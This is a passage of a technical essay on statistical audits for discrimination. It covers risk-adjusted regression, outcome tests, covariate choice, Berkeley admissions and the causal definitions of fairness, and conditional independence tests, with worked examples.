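The example illustrates both errors an auditor can make in choosing L. Included-variable bias occurs when L contains a variable that should not excuse a disparity, as when conditioning on postcode hides a 40-point disparity even though postcode is irrelevant to repayment. Omitted-variable bias occurs when L lacks a relevant variable that differs between groups. If postcode is a legitimate factor, omitting it creates a spurious disparity of the same size.

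Ian Ayres introduced the term included-variable bias and illustrated it with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Jung and colleagues give a more blatant example, a study of sex discrimination that controls for the pitch of people's voices. They consider omitted-variable bias the usual case, since researchers can rarely measure everything that a loan officer or police officer took into account. An auditor with full access to a classifier can see all of its inputs, which makes it easier to avoid omitting variables but also easy to condition on every input, and that can introduce included-variable bias.

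Many disputed variables are only partly justified. Income, for example, may be a legitimate input that a classifier weights too heavily. Leaving such a variable out of the audit overstates the unjustified disparity, while including it excuses all of the disparity associated with it. Ayres suggested including the variable but capping its coefficient at a level the decision-maker can justify. Jung and colleagues doubt that these caps would be easy to set and defend, and they propose a way to set them from the data.

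### Risk-adjusted regression

Their method, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of covariates with a single one, the estimated probability of the true outcome. It has three steps.

1. The auditor estimates each person's risk from all the available information, including suspected proxies and the protected attribute. For a loan, this is the chance that the applicant would default. The auditor fits the model to people whose outcomes are known and then applies it to everyone.
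2. The auditor compares the groups at equal risk, using a regression of the decision on group and risk alone. Postcode now counts only as far as it helps to predict the outcome.
3. The auditor calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the answer.

The regression in the second step is

log-odds of the decision = θ_A + g(risk),

where the odds are the probability of the decision divided by the probability of its opposite, and g is a curve that describes how decisions respond to risk. The difference in θ between the groups measures the disparity.

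If 70% of applicants would repay in every postcode, they all have the same risk, and the risk-adjusted gap is the full 40 points. If the repayment rates are 90% in P and 50% elsewhere, the audit compares applicants in P only with each other, and the gap disappears. If the rates are 71% and 69%, a comparison at exactly equal risk would still separate the two postcodes and show no gap, so the classifier would again pass trivially. But an auditor who treated risks within five points of each other as equal would find all 40 points. Choosing the width of the risk bands, or the shape of g, therefore means judging how large a difference in risk can justify a large difference in treatment.

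Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers made these decisions, not a classifier, but the calculation is the same. An officer who suspected that a stopped person had a weapon could frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. The output is whether the officer frisked the person, and the true outcome is whether the person was carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers trained their risk model on frisks from the first two years and applied it to all stops in the last two.

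| Conditioning set | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded covariates | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything on record made the disparity look small. The records include reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers noted at different rates for different races but which hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting instead for the estimated risk that someone had a weapon made the disparity larger than the raw figure, because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed than the Black and Hispanic people they stopped. The model's average risk estimates were 2.7% for white people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

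A simulation by Jung and colleagues supports this reading. They generated artificial frisks from the recorded covariates, without using race. At equal risk, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. A regression on all the covariates found roughly equal treatment, as expected from the trivial pass. Risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures.

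In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel later studied about 1.5 million police stops made in California in 2022. They also found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of similar risk. They calculated that searching everyone above a fixed level of risk could have turned up more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. A claimant in a disparate impact case looks for this kind of less unequal alternative.

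### Where risk adjustment fails

The weakest part of the method is the risk estimate. Nobody knows whether the people officers did not frisk had weapons, so Jung and colleagues start by assuming that these people were as likely to be armed as frisked people with the same recorded characteristics. If officers chose to frisk people who gave suspicious answers, the model overstates the risk of the people they did not frisk.

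Lenders have the same difficulty with rejected applicants. When a classifier alone decides, the decision depends only on recorded inputs, so no private suspicion can distort the estimate. But a classifier is also more consistent than a police force, and may reject every applicant with a certain combination of inputs, as it does outside postcode P. The auditor then has no outcomes from which to estimate those applicants' risk.

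The recorded outcome may also be biased. If police look harder for drugs in one group, a model trained on drug arrests will estimate a higher risk for that group, and adjusting for that estimate will make the extra searches look justified. Weapon recovery is less prone to this bias, though it still depends on how thoroughly an officer searches. Sometimes the outcome is the wrong one to use, as with a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it.

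Researchers disagree about whether the risk model should include the protected attribute. Jung and colleagues include it because omitting it can distort the estimates. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. Grossman and colleagues accept this reason but warn that including race can mask disparate treatment, especially by a decision-maker who uses race to predict risk.

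Neither approach reveals the proxy in the earlier case, where postcode predicts repayment only through group membership. If the model includes group, everyone in group a has a 90% chance of repaying and everyone in group b has a 60% chance, so no two people from different groups have the same risk. If the model omits group, the chances are 81% in P and 69% elsewhere, and an audit that adjusts for them treats the whole gap as justified.

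Risk adjustment also works better for auditing human decisions than for auditing an accurate classifier. The New York officers responded only weakly to risk, and frisked even the people least likely to be armed more than 40% of the time. A lender's classifier, by contrast, may already approve applicants according to their estimated risk. If the auditor estimates risk from the same records with the same inputs, the two estimates will largely agree, and the classifier will pass the audit regardless of any biases in the records.

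Factors other than risk can also be legitimate. For example, a city may have better reason to search for weapons near a school than elsewhere. Jung and colleagues allow an auditor to add such factors to the regression, as they did with location in New York, but acknowledge that this can bring back included-variable bias.

### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no conditioning set and compares outcomes among the people who were approved. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender has apparently held Black applicants to a higher standard. Becker's test reverses the usual comparison by looking for a difference in Y among people with the same Ŷ. It is useful because an auditor doesn't need to know everything the lender considered.

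But the test can indicate discrimination where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender approves everyone whose chance is at least 90%. Its white borrowers repay 95% of the time and its Black borrowers 99%, so the test suggests that the lender held Black applicants to a higher standard, although it applied the same one to everybody. Detecting a double standard requires comparing how the lender treats borderline applicants, but the repayment rate averages over everyone approved. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

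The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose half of a lender's white applicants have a 98% chance of repaying and half have a 92% chance, and the lender approves them all. Half of its Black applicants have a 95% chance and half have a 92% chance, but it approves only those at 95%. Both groups of borrowers repay 95% of the time, even though the lender turns away Black applicants who are as likely to repay as some white applicants it accepts.

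Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates both each group's distribution of risk and the standard that officers applied to that group. The data alone do not determine both, so the answer depends partly on the statistical model the analyst assumes.

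Equalised odds has a similar weakness. Grossman and colleagues imagine a judge who releases every low-risk defendant and detains every high-risk one. If released, 10% of low-risk and 40% of high-risk defendants would break the terms. One group has 30 high-risk defendants out of 100 and the other has 40. Among defendants who would have complied, the judge releases 78% of the first group but 69% of the second, even though the judge treats defendants with the same risk alike.

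The test in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines approval rates with outcomes. It reports discrimination against group b only if b has both a lower approval rate than group a and a higher repayment rate among borrowers. Gaebler and Goel prove that the two can occur together only if the lender holds b to a higher standard. Suppose the standard for b is no higher than for a. If b is more reliable overall, the lender will approve its members at least as often as a's, and if b is less reliable, its borrowers will repay no more often than a's.

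The proof assumes that as the estimated chance of repayment rises, group b's share of applicants either never falls or never rises. The assumption can fail when one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same 50% threshold to everyone, yet one group has a lower approval rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%). They found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. When they applied the test to searches in 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies, they found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

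A positive result from the combined test is good evidence of discrimination, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that there is none. In the postcode example, if 70% of applicants would repay wherever they live, borrowers from both groups repay equally often. The test then finds no discrimination, even though the postcode rule doesn't help predict repayment and puts group b at a 40-point disadvantage.

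### Exempt and non-exempt disparity

Some researchers try to divide a disparity into the part that legitimate covariates explain and the part they don't. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) calls these the exempt and non-exempt parts. The paper assumes that someone has already identified the "critical" features, which correspond to L. In hiring a software engineer, for example, a coding test might be critical and reference letters might not.

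An obvious measure of the non-exempt part is conditional mutual information, or how much information the output provides about the protected attribute once L is known. It is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, but it does not always shrink when the auditor adds a covariate to L.

Dutta and colleagues give the example of a job advertisement that a website shows to men with good coding skills and women with poor ones. If half of each sex has good skills, half of the men and half of the women see the advertisement, so demographic parity holds. Conditioning on skill reveals that every skilled man sees the advertisement and no skilled woman does. In this case, conditioning on too few covariates hides a disparity rather than creating a false one.

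Adding a covariate can also create a disparity. Suppose a classifier selects exactly the skilled applicants, who are 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. A former manager, whose ratings the classifier does not use, rated all of them highly, along with 25 unskilled men but no unskilled women. Among highly rated applicants, the classifier selects 50 of 75 men (67%) and all 50 women. The manager's bias therefore leads an audit that conditions on the rating to report a 33-point gap in favour of women, although sex has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

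To avoid these problems, Dutta and colleagues use a causal model. Their measure of total disparity is zero only if changing a person's protected attribute, along with everything it causes, would leave the output unchanged. They list six properties that a measure of the non-exempt part of the disparity should have. For example, it should never increase when the auditor declares another feature critical, and it should be zero when every feature is critical. Their causal measure has all six, and they prove that no measure based on the observed data alone can.

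An auditor without a causal model must therefore accept some kind of error. Conditional mutual information can detect disparities like the one in the job advertisement, but it can also raise false alarms. Dutta and colleagues propose unique information instead, which measures only the information about the protected attribute that the output reveals and the critical features do not. Adding critical features never increases this measure, but it misses disparities that cancel out in the overall figures.

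### Factors left out

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, tested what happens when an auditor has only some of the relevant factors. They simulated people with three kinds of features: confounders, which influenced both group membership and the true outcome; features that influenced only the outcome; and noise. Group and outcome were independent given all the confounders. They then varied how many confounders they conditioned on, always keeping the other features, and ran 200 simulations at each setting.

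The estimated dependence between group and outcome and the rate at which the test rejected independence both changed with the conditioning set. Every set included the features that influenced only the outcome, but these could not make up for missing confounders. So covariates that predict the outcome well do not necessarily remove omitted-variable bias. Rudoler and colleagues tested the true outcome, Y, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier's output.

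They also analysed real records of American law students and found that the average estimated chance of passing the bar exam was 19 percentage points higher for white students than for others. But the conditional mutual information given the educational, demographic and economic features on record was only 0.0001, with a confidence interval that included zero. This result does not show whether those features justify the gap.

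An auditor who suspects that a factor is missing can still calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a gap. Suppose the auditor sees the 40-point gap among applicants with the same income but cannot see their savings. If having savings raises the chance of approval by d in both groups, and the share of people with savings is s higher in group a, then savings produce a gap of d × s. Savings explain all 40 points only if d × s equals 0.4. For example, if savings are 50 points more common in group a, they must raise the chance of approval by 80 points. Neither d nor s can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.4. Someone who knows the lending business can judge whether such a strong factor is plausible.

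The third step of risk-adjusted regression is a more elaborate version of this calculation. Jung and colleagues assumed an unrecorded factor, such as a suspicious answer, that could up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could have any prevalence in each racial group. To check that this allowed for enough error, they deleted 20 recorded variables from their simulated data and confirmed that the resulting range still contained the true disparities. In the real data, Black and Hispanic people remained more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk, even under the assumptions least favourable to that finding.

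Other methods express the same idea with a single number. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024), the number is 1 if there is no hidden confounding and rises without limit as it grows stronger. The auditor can increase the number until the data no longer establish a disparity, then report that value. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) attaches a similar analysis to a verdict of non-compliance. Under the strongest confounding it considers, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.21, still far above the tolerance of 0.05.

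Sensitivity analysis deals only with omitted variables. It can show that no plausible hidden factor explains a gap, but not whether a known factor, such as postcode, justifies one.

### Choosing covariates in order to pass

A firm that chooses its own conditioning set has an incentive to choose one that lets it pass the audit. With ten optional covariates, it has 1,024 possible sets to choose from. New York's police could have cited the figure of 1.2 from the regression on all recorded covariates, while their critics could have cited the figure of 2.0.

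Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this kind of selection with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They describe firms that report only the protected attributes, or only the fairness criteria, on which a system does well. Their main example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high score. The tool's maker replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. ProPublica had conditioned on the true outcome and the company on the score. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of bad faith, but the case shows how much freedom auditors have in choosing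 what to condition on.

The usual protection against p-hacking does not help when a firm is looking for a pass. It requires stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This reduces false reports of a disparity, but it also makes every test easier to pass.

Publishing more results is a better remedy. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that the same model can get very different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated. It proposes a "multiverse analysis", which computes the score under every plausible combination of evaluation choices. Publishing all the scores prevents a firm from hiding the unfavourable ones. But readers may struggle to interpret 1,024 gaps, and a conditioning set that nobody would defend counts as much as a sensible one.

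A short, ordered series of conditioning sets is easier to read. An auditor of the hypothetical lender might report the gap with no covariates, then add income, debts, length of employment and finally postcode. If the gap stayed near 40 points until postcode was added and then fell to zero, readers could see that the verdict depended on postcode. If postcode came first, the gap would vanish immediately and the other covariates would appear to explain nothing, so it makes sense to start with the covariates that both sides accept and add the most disputed ones last.

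The auditor should also fix the series before seeing any results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend that auditors do as researchers in the sciences do and register their plans with a neutral party. Huang and Hooker propose an audit protocol that fixes every design choice in advance and allows a verdict of Pass, Fail or Insufficient Information. The third verdict blocks another way to cheat, in which a firm could add covariates until each comparison contained too few people for any gap to be statistically significant, and then claim a pass. Under the protocol, a pass requires positive evidence that the gap is within a set tolerance.

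Registering the conditioning set in advance is a weaker safeguard when the firm plans its own audit. The firm already holds the data, so it can privately try every conditioning set and register one that makes its classifier look fair. A regulator or an independent auditor can prevent this by choosing the conditioning sets instead.

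## What does a pass or a fail say about discrimination?

Even when an independent auditor chooses the conditioning set, the audit only shows whether the groups' outputs match at each value of L. An allegation of discrimination is usually a claim about causes. A woman who says that a university rejected her because of her sex means that it would have admitted her if she had been a man, and no table of admission rates can show that. To infer it from the table, an auditor has to make assumptions about how the data arose. Statisticians have argued about those assumptions for about fifty years, using Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions data.

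### The Berkeley figures

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied one autumn's applications to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. Overall, the departments admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. But the researchers reported that few departments had admitted significantly more of one sex than expected, and that about as many of these favoured women as men.

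*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
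| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if both sexes had chosen departments in the same proportions, the departments overall would have admitted 39% of the men and 43% of the women. A pattern that disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data into subgroups is an example of Simpson's paradox.

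Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that the outcome may still be unfair because of what led women to apply to particular departments. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the data contain no measure of applicants' qualifications, so even the conclusion about the committees is open to doubt. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination against them.

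### Mediators, confounders and colliders

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. At Berkeley, sex influenced the choice of department, and department influenced the chance of admission, so department was a mediator. Conditioning on department removes the part of the admissions gap that arises through department choice.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. The statistician William Kruskal raised the possibility of one in Bickel's analysis in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), he showed that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, could make the analysis wrong if it affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

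But department would then also be a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Two unrelated causes of a collider usually become related among people with the same value of it. If most of the women who apply to a department are local and most of the men are from elsewhere, sex helps to predict residence among that department's applicants, even if it doesn't among applicants to the university as a whole.

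Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each sex live in the state. The first department prefers state residents and discriminates against women.

| First department | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Residents admitted | 20 of 25 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Non-residents admitted | 30 of 75 (40%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| All admitted | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

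The other department gets the remaining applicants and prefers non-residents, so its table is the same with the first two rows swapped. Both departments put women at a 20-point disadvantage, and both pass an audit that conditions on department alone. If the first department stopped discriminating and admitted women at the men's rates, it would admit 70 of its 100 women and 50 of its 100 men, and the audit would show a 20-point gap in favour of women. Both errors are forms of omitted-variable bias.

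In a classifier audit, the remaining inputs, W, can have the same role as residence. An auditor with records of these inputs can check whether they differ between the groups within each level of L, which Bickel could not do for residence.

Whether a variable is a collider depends on which outcome the auditor studies. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, describe a classifier that predicts the salaries of six people with the same education. It predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B, so two of the three white people get the high prediction but only one of the three Black people does. Comparing people in the same suburb hides this gap, and the paper attributes the hiding to collider bias. That explanation fits people's true salaries, because race and salary both affect where people live. But the classifier's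 prediction doesn't affect where anyone lives. Suburb instead mediates the effect of race on the prediction, and conditioning on it is a mistake only because suburb has no legitimate bearing on salary.

### Pearl's direct effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates the direct effect of sex on admission from the indirect effect that passes through department. He distinguishes observing that someone applied to a department from making them apply there, and writes the intervention as do(L = d). The controlled direct effect in a department is the difference in admission rates that would result if everyone had to apply there and only the sex on the application form varied.

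For the natural direct effect, applicants keep the departments they chose and only the sex on the form changes. If there are no hidden common causes, the natural direct effect of changing women's forms to "male" is

Σ_d [P(Ŷ = 1 | man, d) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, d)] × P(d | woman).

The bracket is the gap in department d, and the last term is the share of women who applied there. In the six largest departments, the sum is almost exactly zero. These departments admitted 30% of the women, and would also have admitted 30% at the men's rates. Changing men's forms to "female", however, would have raised the men's admission rate from 44.5% to 51.5%, because far more men than women applied to department A, where women were admitted at a higher rate.

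Bhadane and colleagues warn that the natural direct effect, like conditional demographic disparity, can be zero when departments have opposite biases. Pearl recognises Kruskal's objection, and a diagram in his textbook *Causality* includes applicants' career objectives and unrecorded aptitude. But his analysis assumes that the data include the common causes of department choice and admission.

### What a test can establish without hidden confounders

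Bhadane and colleagues compare four definitions of a fair admissions process:

- Observational: within each department, admission is independent of sex.
- Graphical: the causal graph has no arrow from sex to admission.
- Interventional: the controlled direct effect of sex is zero in every department.
- Counterfactual: no applicant's result in any given department would change if their sex were different.

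These definitions are not equivalent, but if there are no hidden common causes, an auditor with only observational data has to test all of them by checking whether Ŷ ⊥ A | L. If the data satisfy this condition, a fair process could have produced them, one with no arrow from sex to admission, in which sex influences the choice of department and each department admits men and women at the same rate. If the condition fails, no fair process could have produced the data, so the admissions are unfair by all four definitions.

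A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. A committee could toss a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. It would admit half of each sex and pass the test, yet every applicant would have had the opposite result if their sex had been different. An auditor can rule out such cases only by assuming faithfulness, which means that effects do not cancel exactly. A department with no female applicants also passes, regardless of how it would have treated a woman who applied. After a pass, the data fit both a fair process and an unfair one, so Bhadane and colleagues call fairness in the three causal senses "undecidable".

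### The instrumental-variable inequalities

If a hidden factor may affect both department and admission, a fail is no longer conclusive either, as the example with residents showed. But a fair process still cannot produce every pattern of data.

An instrumental variable affects a treatment and has no effect on the outcome except through that treatment. Economists use such variables to estimate the effects of treatments when there are hidden confounders. If sex has no direct effect on admission, it is an instrumental variable, with department as the treatment. The data must then satisfy inequalities that Pearl published in 1995. For every department d,

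P(L = d, Ŷ = 1 | woman) + P(L = d, Ŷ = 0 | man) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with "woman" and "man" exchanged.

To see why, let q be the share of all applicants department d would admit if they applied. If sex has no direct effect and the hidden factors are equally common in both sexes, q is the same for women and men. The women who applied to d and got in are among those d would admit, so they make up at most a fraction q of all women. The men who applied to d and did not get in are among those d would reject, so they make up at most a fraction 1 − q of all men. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

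For example, suppose 80% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 90% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants. Then 72% of all men apply there and are admitted, while 64% of all women apply there and are rejected. These shares sum to 1.36, so no hidden factor of this kind can explain the gap.

Bhadane and colleagues prove that the graphical, interventional and counterfactual definitions all reduce to these inequalities when confounding is possible. They also prove that, for two sexes, two outcomes and any number of departments, any figures that satisfy the inequalities could have come from a process without a direct effect, so the same data can't support a stricter test.

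They then drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, and every set satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that these data cannot show whether the admissions were fair. Bickel and colleagues had reached a firmer conclusion only by assuming no hidden confounders.

No set of decisions by these departments could have violated the inequalities. The sum for a department cannot exceed the share of women who applied there plus the share of men who did. That total was highest for department C, where 32% of the women and 12% of the men applied. Even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44. Satisfying the inequalities is therefore no evidence that the committees were fair.

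The same approach also gives very wide limits for the controlled direct effect. In department A, the effect of being female on the chance of admission could lie anywhere between −84 and +80 percentage points. The observed gap was 20 points in women's favour.

Bhadane and colleagues also studied 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. The gap remained within academic fields, so the process was unfair if there were no hidden confounders. If hidden confounders were possible, the verdict was again "undecidable".

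The inequalities are least useful when L has many values. If a lender's audit divides applicants into twenty income bands, one band will rarely contain most of both groups. Recording the hidden factor is then much more informative than testing whether one could exist.

### People missing from the data

The analysis so far assumes that selection into the data does not distort the comparison. Bhadane and colleagues leave this problem open, but they argue that selection would not change their conclusion about Berkeley, because it only adds possible explanations of the data. Selection can still matter a great deal to an auditor who wants a definite answer.

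Suppose a recruiter screens job applicants before a classifier sees them. Each group contains 100 strong and 100 weak applicants, but the audit file does not record ability. The recruiter is much more lenient towards weak applicants from group a, and the classifier is harsher on applicants from group b, whether they are strong or weak.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates who pass the recruiter | 80 | 80 |
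| Weak candidates who pass the recruiter | 80 | 20 |
| Strong candidates the classifier approves | 60 (75%) | 48 (60%) |
| Weak candidates the classifier approves | 20 (25%) | 2 (10%) |
| Approvals among those who pass the recruiter | 80 of 160 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Approvals among all applicants | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The classifier puts group b at a 15-point disadvantage at each level of ability, yet an audit of the people who reached it finds equal approval rates. Those people had already passed the recruiter, and passing is a collider because it depends on both group and ability. The group b candidates who pass are stronger on average than the others, which offsets the classifier's bias in the approval rates.

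If the classifier instead approved 75% of strong and 25% of weak candidates in both groups, it would approve 65 of group b's 100 candidates (65%) and still 80 of group a's 160 (50%). The audit would show a 15-point disparity against group a, though the classifier treats equally able candidates alike. To avoid both errors, the auditor needs a record of candidates' ability. Data on the people the recruiter rejected would show the gap between 40% and 25% in the whole process, but not how much of it came from the classifier.

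Real datasets show signs of selection or hidden common causes. *Conditional Independence Tests*, which analyzes two datasets common in fairness research, finds that race is associated with age and sex among the defendants in the COMPAS data. In a sample of 20,000 people from census data, sex is associated with age and race. A person's sex does not cause their race, and neither dataset records anything that could explain the association. If the groups differ in unexplained ways before any decision, q may differ between them too, and a violation of the inequalities would no longer prove a direct effect.

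### Whether race and sex are separable causes

Pearl's diagrams also assume modularity, meaning that an analyst can change one arrow, such as the one from sex to department, without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that sex and race lack this property.

They compare sex with being Catholic. Believing that the Pope is infallible is part of what Catholicism is, rather than a cause or effect of it. An individual Catholic can reject the belief, but if the whole Church dropped it, being Catholic would mean something different. If the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means, an estimate of how Berkeley would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to mathematics describes a world where sex means something different, and may not show whether Berkeley discriminated in the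 actual world.

Their argument also concerns why discrimination is wrong. A committee member who rejected people with attached earlobes would act irrationally, and perhaps cruelly, but earlobes have no wider social significance. Discrimination by sex is a distinctive wrong because sex shapes people's education, careers and standing. An analyst who isolates the effect of "sex on its own" removes the connections that make the effect objectionable.

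Conditional independence only describes frequencies, so it does not depend on race or sex being a cause. The objection applies when an auditor interprets a gap as the effect of sex, or treats department as separate from sex to justify conditioning on department.

Some defenders of causal analysis replace race with something narrower, such as the decision-maker's perception of it or a signal like a name. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend race itself as a cause. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, yet it is still true that the bird pecks because the object is red. They argue that race can likewise be a cause at a higher level of description while being made up of features such as names, schooling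 and family history at a lower level.

The analogy works best if every way of changing the lower-level features has about the same effect, as every change from a red shade to a blue one does for the bird. Race may not meet this condition, because replacing a typically white name on a CV with a typically Black one may affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that the condition holds.

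Their account also allows an auditor to hold a feature fixed even if it is part of what race or sex means. Department could be part of what sex means and still belong in the conditioning set, if men and women who apply to the same department have a claim to equal treatment. Whether they have that claim is a moral judgement, and such judgements can decide a case. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a gay man whose employer had fired him. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a gay woman, whom the employer would also have fired, and found none.

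## How are the tests computed?

The choice of test depends mainly on the legitimate covariates, L. If L is a department or an income band, many people share each value, and the auditor can compare them directly. If L is an exact income together with debts and years of employment, hardly any two people match, so the auditor needs a model of what usually happens to people with similar covariates.

### Comparing people within strata

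A stratum is the set of people who share one value of L. For yes-or-no decisions and a few large strata, the standard choice is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. In each stratum the auditor works out how many members of group a would get approval if approvals were spread evenly over everyone in it:

E(l) = n_a(l) × m(l) / n(l),

where n_a(l) is the number of people from group a, m(l) the number of approvals and n(l) the number of people. The actual number, x(l), differs from E(l) partly by chance. If the null hypothesis holds, its variance is

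V(l) = n_a(l) × n_b(l) × m(l) × [n(l) − m(l)] / [n(l)² × (n(l) − 1)].

The test adds up the differences and compares the total with its variance:

CMH = [Σ (x(l) − E(l))]² / Σ V(l).

When there is no disparity, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here is the calculation for the altered loan data, in which the lender approves 30% of group a's low earners and 20% of group b's.

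| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group a, x | 480 | 120 |
| Expected, E | 480 | 94.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 25.5 |
| Variance, V | 32.0 | 46.0 |

The statistic is 25.5² / 78.0, or about 8.3, which gives a p-value of 0.004. Comparing low earners alone gave a smaller p-value, 0.0002, because the high earners add to the variance here but not to the difference.

Since the test adds the differences before squaring them, gaps in opposite directions cancel. For example, the lender approves 80 of group a's 100 high earners and 60 of group b's 100, but 20 of a's 100 low earners and 40 of b's 100. Group a's approvals differ from the expected counts by +10 and −10, so the statistic is exactly zero. Pearson's chi-squared test squares the differences before adding them, by summing (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of group and decision in every stratum.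 For this lender the sum is 19.0, with two degrees of freedom (one for each stratum), and the p-value is about 0.00007.

The chi-squared distribution only approximates how these statistics behave, and the approximation can be poor when strata are small. A permutation test does without it. The auditor leaves everyone's covariates and decisions alone, shuffles the group labels among the people in each stratum, and recalculates the statistic. After B shuffles,

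p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If conditional independence holds, the real labels are no more likely to produce a large statistic than any shuffled set. Kim, Neykov and colleagues point out in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) that this keeps the false rejection rate within its limit at any sample size. Suppose an audit covers two strata of four people, and in each the classifier approves both members of group a and rejects both members of group b. There are six ways to assign the labels in each stratum, which makes 36 in all, and only one favours group a this strongly. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/36, or about 0.03.

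Kim and colleagues applied permutation tests to the six largest Berkeley departments. Pearson's statistic gave a p-value of 0.005, the lowest that 199 shuffles can produce. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test gives about 0.22 on the same admissions data. Most of the departure from independence is in department A, which favoured women. Small gaps in men's favour in departments C and E offset part of it, and the other departments add mostly noise. An auditor who wants to know whether the university favoured one sex overall, after accounting for department, might reasonably prefer the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test. But the hypothesis Ŷ ⊥ A | L concerns every department, and Pearson's test is better suited to testing that.

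Kim and colleagues also ran permutation tests with a statistic that Canonne and colleagues introduced in 2018. The statistic estimates how far the mix of groups and decisions in each stratum is from independence, and gives large strata more weight. The p-value was 0.04, or 0.03 with a variant that Kim and colleagues adapted from the same work. This weighting makes a disparity easier to detect when it affects large strata, but harder when it affects small ones.

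These methods do not work well when L is continuous or includes many covariates. Ten covariates with three levels each make 59,049 strata, most of which would be empty or contain a single person, and a stratum with members of only one group contributes nothing to the test. Broader strata have more members, but people within them differ in ways that may matter to a lender, which brings back omitted-variable bias.

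### Multiplying residuals

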